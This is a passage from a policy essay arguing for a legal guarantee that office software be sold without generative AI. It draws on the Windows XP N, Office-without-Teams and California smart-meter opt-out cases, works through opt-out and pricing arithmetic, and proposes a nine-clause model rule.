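| Getting in the way of other work | Pressing the space bar in Notion can open the AI assistant by accident |
| Turning AI on by default | Strava, an exercise app, added AI comments without an off switch |
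| Presenting AI as magic | Companies mark AI features with sparks and purple gradients |
| Presenting AI as a helpful colleague | Companies choose names such as "Copilot" and "Companion" |

The first four methods make AI harder to avoid, while the last two make it more attractive. Beignon and her co-authors give no counts because their examples come from the programs they happened to use. They also object to generative AI on environmental grounds and were looking for examples of pressure. Their study is good evidence that companies use these designs, but it doesn't measure how many people use AI because of them.

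Apple's tracking prompt suggests that design can strongly affect what people choose. iPhones used to have a setting that limited tracking by advertisers, and most owners did not change it. In 2021 Apple began to require apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The prompt reached people who had never opened the setting, and its two buttons made refusing as easy as agreeing. Estimates of the response vary with the apps and users counted, but in most early ones, more people refused than agreed.

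A permission prompt for AI would probably get fewer refusals than one for tracking, because tracking does nothing visible for the user, whereas an AI tool can draft an email. The wording would also matter. "Would you like help with writing?" and "May AI read your documents?" could describe the same feature, but I would not expect people to answer them the same way.

Microsoft gave Australian subscribers a similar choice, with money at stake, when it offered refunds to those who moved to the Classic plan. Neither Microsoft nor the ACCC appears to have published how many accepted. If 30% of the 2.7 million subscribers in the case did, about 810,000 people had been paying for AI features they would rather have done without. A rate of only 2%, or about 54,000 people, would make it seem less likely that Firefox's low figure was due to where Mozilla put the switch.

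### An example with 100 million users

Suppose a program with 100 million users includes AI, and turning it off saves no money. If the Parks survey is right about these users, 24 million would rather not have the AI, 18 million want it, and 58 million don't mind. The other numbers here are assumptions. If the switch is deep in the settings, 10% of the objectors know about it and 40% of those use it, which comes to 960,000 people, or about 1% of users, as in Firefox. If the seller puts the switch on the main screen, 80% of the objectors know about it and 40% of those use it, or 7.7 million people. If the program makes everyone choose before continuing, all 24 million refuse the AI.

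The same 1% could come from a much smaller group. Suppose only 2.5 million people object, but all of them look for the switch and 40% use it. There are still 18 million enthusiasts, so 79.5 million people now don't mind.

| How users can refuse | If 24 million object | If 2.5 million object |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden switch | 1 million | 1 million |
| Visible switch | 7.7 million | 1 million |
| Forced choice, and everyone who doesn't mind keeps the AI | 24 million | 2.5 million |
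| Forced choice, and a quarter of those who don't mind refuse | 38.5 million | 22.4 million |

Firefox's figure therefore doesn't show whether a quarter of users dislike a product or hardly anyone does. A visible switch shows this much better. A forced choice can exaggerate how many people object, because it also counts people who have no real preference and might be swayed by the wording.

The evidence is too thin for a precise forecast, but if a seller showed both versions side by side at the same price, 5% to 25% of customers might choose the one without AI. The lower figure is slightly above the share of Firefox users who turned off anything, and the upper figure is close to the share of objectors in the Parks survey. A saving of a few dollars a month could raise the share above 30%, though automatic renewal would lower it.

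### Adoption and revenue

If a quarter of customers chose the version without AI, the use of AI would fall by much less than a quarter. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that how often people used AI was the best predictor of how much they would have to be paid to give it up, so the people who leave would mostly be those who use it least. In their sample, 15% used AI rarely, 41% occasionally and 44% frequently. Suppose these groups use it once, five times and 30 times a month, respectively. If all the rare users and half the occasional ones left, the number of users would fall by 36%, but total use would fall by only about 8%.

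This weakens the objection that a guarantee would seriously slow the adoption of useful AI. The stronger objection is that some of the people who left would have come to like AI, as a few of the sceptics in North Carolina did. A trial period before the choice would answer much of that objection.

A switch to turn off the AI costs the seller no subscription income, because everyone keeps paying the same price. If the 24 million objectors in the example instead moved to a version without AI for $2 a month less, the seller would lose $576 million a year, or $924 million if 38.5 million people moved. Lower computing costs would offset some of this loss. This may explain why sellers willing to provide a switch are often unwilling to offer a discount.

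### What usage figures mean

A count of AI users can include people who never asked for AI. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) studied 900 people's web browsing and found that about 18% of their Google searches in 2025 produced an AI summary. The share has probably risen since Google overhauled search in May 2026. If Google counts everyone who sees a summary as a user, its total rises when it shows more summaries.

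Clicks are also hard to interpret. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, against 15% of visits to pages without one, and they were more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary. They may have found their answer in the summary, or given up. The searches may also have differed, because Google doesn't choose at random which ones get a summary.

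Asking people what they use avoids some of these problems. In Pew's survey, 17% of Americans said they used Copilot, even though Microsoft has put it into Windows and Office. But people can forget what they have used, or not realise that a feature they use is called Copilot.

The most informative figure would be the share of people who turn a feature on when it is off by default. Google is well placed to supply this figure because the default for its automatic meeting notes differs between plans. If 60% of meetings had notes on plans where they are on by default, and 10% on plans where they are off, the default would probably explain much of the difference. Customers on different plans may also differ in size, so a fairer test would vary the default at random among customers on the same plan.

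## What a legal guarantee would have to specify

A law that required software companies only to "offer a version without AI" would let them decide what that version lacked, what it cost and when to discontinue it. A company that didn't want to sell it could comply by making it so unattractive that nobody bought it. Legislators would have to settle which features count as AI, which sellers the duty covers, whether an off switch is enough, what the version without AI costs, how long it must stay available, and when other people's safety overrides the buyer's wishes.

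Regulators have dealt with most of these questions before. They have made companies offer Windows without its media player, Office without its meeting program, and electricity without a smart meter.

### Windows without its media player

In March 2004 the European Commission decided that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by tying Windows Media Player, a program for music and video, to Windows. It gave Microsoft 90 days to offer PC makers and customers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) a version of Windows without the player. Microsoft could also keep selling Windows with the player included.

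The Commission tried to stop Microsoft from spoiling the plain version. Microsoft could not make it run worse, give a discount to buyers who took the player, punish PC makers who refused the player, or use Windows to promote its own player over rivals. Regulators also rejected nine names that Microsoft suggested, including "Windows XP Reduced Media Edition", which they thought would discourage sales, according to Fox News (2015).

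But they did not require a lower price. Microsoft listed the plain version, Windows XP N, at the same price as the full one, and no PC maker installed it (Bekker, 2005, *Windows XP N Stands for 'No Sales'*). By April 2006, Microsoft had sold 1,787 copies of XP N to shops and distributors, against some 35.5 million copies of XP (InternetNews, *Microsoft Begins Defense of Self Against EU*), or about one for every 20,000.

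Microsoft told the court that poor sales of XP N, the version of Windows without its media player, proved nobody wanted the product. A lawyer for a group of its rivals replied that they proved Microsoft's hold on the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft Cites ‘Errors’ by EU Antitrust Panel*. The price explains the poor sales better than either argument. About 90% of Windows sales were copies preinstalled on new computers. PC makers could add a rival's player to either version, but ordinary Windows also included Microsoft's player at no extra charge. Economides and Lianos (2010), in *A Critical Appraisal of Remedies in the E.U. Microsoft Cases*, thought it "almost mathematically certain" that XP N would sell badly on those terms.

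Hardly anyone minded having the media player, but some people would choose a product without AI even at the same price. If the law guaranteed them a version without AI at that price, probably far more than one buyer in 20,000 would take it, provided they could choose for themselves instead of depending on a PC maker's choice.

### Office without Teams

The Commission did deal with price in a later case. Slack, which makes workplace messaging software, complained in July 2020 that Microsoft was tying Teams to its office suites for businesses. On 12 September 2025 the Commission made Microsoft's promises in the case legally binding, according to *Commission accepts commitments offered by Microsoft to address competition concerns*. For seven years Microsoft must sell the suites without Teams at a lower price, and web pages advertising a suite with Teams must also show the one without it. After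 consulting other companies, the Commission got Microsoft to widen the price gap on some suites by 50%.

Microsoft published the minimum gaps, which it applied worldwide from 1 November 2025.

| Suite | Minimum monthly saving per person without Teams |
|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 E3 and E5, Office 365 E3 and E5 | €8.00 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Standard and Premium, Office 365 E1 | €3.00 |
| Microsoft 365 Business Basic | €1.50 |

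Microsoft must also charge at least €8 for the full version of Teams on its own. Otherwise it could sell the cheaper suite and add Teams for a few cents, in effect giving it away again. If Microsoft discounts a suite with Teams, it must offer the same percentage discount on the suite without it. Customers in Europe who bought multi-year contracts directly from Microsoft can switch once a year for five years.

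These terms are much stronger than those of 2004, but the early effect on the market has been small. In *What Did Microsoft’s Teams Unbundling Really Achieve for the UCaaS Market?*, McCann (2026) put Teams' share of the market for such tools at over 40% and Slack's at about 13%. In a survey of more than 400 people who decide on Teams for British and American organisations, 84% said they would have bought it even if it had been sold separately. The survey covered only organisations that had Teams, so it missed those that had already chosen another product.

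A firm that drops Teams usually has to pay for a replacement. With 10,000 staff, it would save $85,500 a month at Microsoft's rate of $8.55 each, but would spend $150,000 a month on Slack's Business+ plan. A firm that drops an AI assistant because it wants none needs no replacement, so it keeps the whole saving. The Teams case may therefore understate how many customers would respond to a discount on office software without AI.

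It also exposed a gap in the rule, because Microsoft can keep the required difference between two prices while raising both. On the day the new prices took effect, Microsoft began to withdraw volume discounts from large customers, and some estimates put the resulting increases at 12% to 15%.

### Electricity without a smart meter

Smart meters record electricity use at short intervals and usually send the readings by radio. Some Californians objected to them, and in 2012 the state's Public Utilities Commission let Pacific Gas and Electric customers keep or return to an analogue meter for a fee. The commission's president, Michael Peevey, said it was "not reversing that transition" to smart meters but recognising that some customers preferred analogue ones.

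In December 2014 the CPUC settled the terms on which customers of the state's large private utilities could refuse the meter. A household pays $75 at the start and $10 a month, or $10 at the start and $5 a month if it qualifies for the low-income rate. One draft would have made the monthly charge permanent. The CPUC's *Digest of Differences* describes Peevey's alternative, which ended the charge after three years, and PG&E now stops charging after 36 months. Refusing the meter therefore costs $435 in total, or $190 at the low-income rate.

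The fee follows the cost fairly closely. Putting an analogue meter back cost an estimated $416, according to Greentech Media. To save money, the utilities read these meters only every other month. The CPUC found that the utilities had "significantly overestimated" how many people would opt out, and so had greatly overestimated the cost of the scheme. It responded by making them track what they collected against what they spent.

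### What the plain version should cost

| Pricing rule | Case | What a person pays to refuse | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discount | Windows XP N | Nothing extra, and saves nothing | 1,787 copies sold |
| Required discount | Office without Teams | €1.50 to €8 a month less | Little change in market shares so far |
| Surcharge based on cost | California's analogue meters | $435 over three years | Far fewer people than the utilities forecast |

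A surcharge based on cost sounds fair because nobody else has to pay for the objector's preference. It suits meters, where most of the cost comes from sending someone to read each one. It suits software badly, because most of the cost of a second version is fixed. Suppose maintaining the plain version costs F a year, n people choose it, and each of them saves the seller a dollars in AI computing. The surcharge that exactly covers the cost is

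F/n − a.

Suppose a seller has 10 million subscribers, F is $5 million and a is $6. If 1% of subscribers choose the plain version, they must each pay $44 extra a year. If 8.3% choose it, the surcharge is zero, and if 25% do, they should each get a $4 discount. A seller that forecasts low demand can therefore justify a high surcharge, which keeps demand low. California's accounting rule would not fix this, because the seller's records would show the low demand it had forecast.

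For office software, a required discount is the better rule. The simplest discount is the amount the seller raised the price when it added the AI, because the seller chose that figure. For Google Workspace's Business Standard plan, the discount would be $2 per person a month, or $1,200 a year for a firm with 50 staff.

Televisions need a different rule, since makers like Vizio lose money on the set and earn it back from advertising. A required discount would increase the loss on every plain set. A surcharge on plain sets is reasonable, but legislators would have to say whether "cost" includes the advertising income the maker loses on them. If it doesn't, the maker will probably raise the price of all its sets to make up for that income. If it does, the law must limit how much lost income a maker can claim.

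### Which features count

Microsoft argued in 2004 that it "would not be at all clear" which code it had to remove from Windows. It warned that removing all the media code would break other functions, such as the narrator that reads the screen aloud for visually impaired people. The Commission replied that it had not asked Microsoft to remove all of it. Microsoft had defined its own player by choosing which files to ship as Windows Media Player 9, and its rival RealNetworks had shown that a related version of Windows worked without those files.

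The same approach would help with AI. A law could list the functions that the plain version must leave out, such as drafting text or summarising a document. Banning "machine learning" instead would also remove spam filters and live captions, which most objectors want to keep. An inspector could check for the listed functions by using the program, without reading its code.

Lists go out of date, however. One written in 2022 would probably have omitted automatic meeting notes. Legislators could let a regulator add functions later, just as the EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would let the Commission extend a list of banned designs. Relying on each seller's own list of AI features would be easier, but a seller could then reduce its obligations by calling a drafting tool "smart compose" and leaving it off the list.

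### Which sellers and which buyers

Both European cases depended on Microsoft's dominance. In the 2004 decision, the Commission said that a dominant company may have to avoid conduct that would be acceptable from a smaller one. It gave the example of Apple, which bundled its QuickTime player with an operating system that had only 2.9% of the market. Requiring proof of dominance keeps the burden off small firms, but the proof takes a long time. More than five years passed between Slack's complaint and the binding promises, and by then Teams had over 300 million users.

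A threshold based on the number of paying customers would work sooner and would still exempt small firms. If a plain version costs $5 million a year, a company with five million customers could cover it with $1 a year from each. Sellers near the threshold might split one product into two on paper, so the law should count everyone who uses any edition of the suite.

Legislators must also decide who holds the right. In an office it would belong to the employer that pays for the licences, so an employee who dislikes AI would still depend on the employer's choice. With meters, California instead let each household choose, and the CPUC refused to let towns opt out on behalf of their residents. Individual choice suits a meter on someone's own wall but would suit schools less well, because a school that wants to do without AI has to decide for all its pupils.

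### A switch or a separate version

California's utilities wanted to satisfy objectors by turning off their smart meters' radios, according to Utility Dive. The CPUC instead made the utilities supply an analogue meter, because turning off the radio did not meet the objectors' concerns. The decision was easy because the analogue meter cost only $14 more than turning off the radio ($416 against $402).

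In software the difference would usually be larger, and a switch can do more. A seller could build both versions from the same code and lock the AI features off for any account on the plain plan. The customer would have a separate contract and price, and the seller would not have to maintain a second program. Customers would still have to trust the seller, since they cannot see whether a document still reaches an AI model, but an outside auditor with access to the seller's servers could check this. A television owner who has never trusted the maker would be convinced only if the software were left out.

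### How long the duty lasts

A frozen version like Microsoft's Classic plan soon becomes outdated, while a permanent duty would make the seller keep supporting an old design. The seven-year term in the Teams case is a reasonable compromise, if a regulator can extend it while enough people still use the plain version.

The CPUC also wanted a review date so that it could reconsider the opt-out once utilities charged all households different rates at different times of day. An analogue meter shows only the total used, so a household that keeps one cannot easily take part. Something similar could happen in offices if companies start to send each other contracts that only an AI model can conveniently read. The version without AI would then become less useful even though its maker had kept every promise.

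### When other people's safety comes first

For cars, a safety exception would cover most of what a guarantee might otherwise protect, since automatic emergency braking prevents many collisions with people who did not choose the car. Office software needs only a narrow exception, but sellers could describe ordinary features as protective. A tool that reads every email to suggest replies might also catch occasional fraud, and its maker could claim the exception for the whole tool. The seller should therefore have to prove that the feature protects people other than the customer, and that no method without generative AI works nearly as well. It should also have to separate the protective part from the rest.

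### What existing and proposed laws cover

Several laws let people refuse AI in particular situations, but none of them secures a product without it.

| Law | What it gives people | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, in force since 2018 | Protection from serious decisions that a computer makes alone | It covers decisions about a person, not features in a product |
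| California's regulations on automated decisions, with compliance due by 1 January 2027 | A way to opt out when technology replaces human judgement on matters such as jobs, loans and housing | A business can often offer an appeal to a human instead |
| The EU's Digital Markets Act, whose main duties began in March 2024 | A right to uninstall apps that came with the largest companies' operating systems | Removing the Copilot app from Windows does not remove Copilot from Word |
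| Geneva's constitution, amended in June 2023 | A right to digital integrity, including "an offline life" | It mainly binds public authorities |
| The EU's Digital Fairness Act, proposed on 11 November 2026 | Protection from deceptive and manipulative design | It governs how companies sell, not what they must sell |

Article 22 has broad exceptions. A company may let a computer decide if a contract requires it, if another law permits it, or if the person has explicitly agreed. In many of these cases, the person can ask for a human to review the result. This may help a rejected borrower, but it will not help a lawyer who wants a word processor without an assistant.

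About 94% of Geneva's voters approved an amendment to the canton's constitution that includes a right to an offline life. A resident might use that right to demand a paper form or a staffed counter from the tax office, but the amendment does not require Microsoft to sell a product without AI.

The Digital Fairness Act has the best chance of changing how companies treat people who don't want AI. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would ban online designs that are "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", and the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for some widespread breaches. A seller that showed its cheaper plan only to people who had begun to cancel might well break such a rule. But the Act would protect only consumers, so a law firm that buys Workspace would gain nothing. Parliament and the member states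 have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply a year after entering into force.

Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign network European Digital Rights, objects in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal still leaves too much of the work to users. The objection is especially strong here because someone who wants no AI would have to find and check the settings in each product.

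Shoppers in the EU will soon be able to ask for a person instead of a chatbot, according to Wilson, in *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*. In the United States, *Common Chatbot Provisions* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) sorts the requirements in state and federal bills into six groups, including transparency, age checks and liability, but none is a duty to sell a product without AI. The closest thing to an off switch is in the CHATBOT Act, a bill in Congress. It would require family accounts for children under 13 and let parents limit how long their children use a chatbot, according to eWeek's *CHATBOT Act Would Force AI Vendors to Build Parental Controls*, but adults would get no equivalent for themselves.

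### A model rule for office software

A short rule could draw on the parts of the three cases that worked.

1. A company with more than five million paying users of an office suite that includes generative AI must also sell the suite without it. It must do so in every country, shop and reseller's catalogue where it sells the version with AI.
2. Generative AI means any feature that uses a trained model to write, rewrite or summarise text, or to create images, sound, video or code. Spelling correction, translation, captions and spam filters do not count. The regulator may add features to either list.
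3. On the plain version, no generative feature may run, receive the customer's content or advertise itself. The seller may use the same code for both versions, but an independent auditor must check each year that it obeys this clause.
4. Storage, support, security and the ability to open and edit files must be the same on both versions.
5. The plain version must cost less by at least the amount the seller added to the price in the 12 months before and after it introduced the AI. A seller that never sold the suite without AI must deduct its average cost of running the AI instead. Percentage discounts must be equal.
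6. The seller must show both versions and prices side by side at every sale and renewal, and let customers change at each renewal.
7. The duty lasts seven years, and the regulator may extend it. Security fixes must reach both versions on the same day.
8. The seller may keep a generative feature in the plain version if it proves that the feature protects people other than the customer and that nothing else works nearly as well.
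9. The seller must publish the number of customers on each version every year.

Without the 12-month window in clause 5, a seller could raise the price in January for unspecified improvements, add the AI "free" in June, and owe no discount. Clause 1 mentions resellers because the Teams promises are weaker for customers who buy through them. Microsoft lets its partners pass on the annual right to switch but doesn't require them to, and many businesses buy their licences from a partner.

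### Complying in form only

A seller could obey every clause and still defeat the guarantee's purpose by raising both prices. Google could charge $18 for Business Standard and $16 for the plain version. This would preserve the $2 gap, but a firm that once paid $12 and now pays $14 would have to pay $16 for the plain version. A price cap would prevent this, but a regulator would then have to decide each year what office software should cost. That seems like too much intervention for the sake of the guarantee, since sellers are already discouraged from raising both prices by the risk of annoying customers who like AI.

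The seller could also make every new feature available only through the AI. Suppose a spreadsheet gains a better way to clean up messy data, and the only way to use it is to ask the assistant. The feature counts as generative, so the seller may leave it out of the plain version. After five years, the plain version would have the same storage, support and security as the other one but no features newer than 2026. The regulator could ask whether an ordinary menu command would have worked as well, but engineers would often have a credible reason why it wouldn't, and an official would struggle to contradict them.

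Sales staff might discourage customers from buying the version without AI by warning everyone who asks about it that their competitors use AI, or by taking three weeks to prepare a quotation. Microsoft's suggested name for Windows without Media Player shows that a company can discourage buyers with the name alone.

The figures published under clause 9 would help the regulator catch such tactics. If 10% of one company's customers choose the plain version and 0.1% of a similar company's do, the regulator has a good reason to pose as a customer and try to buy the plain version from the second company.
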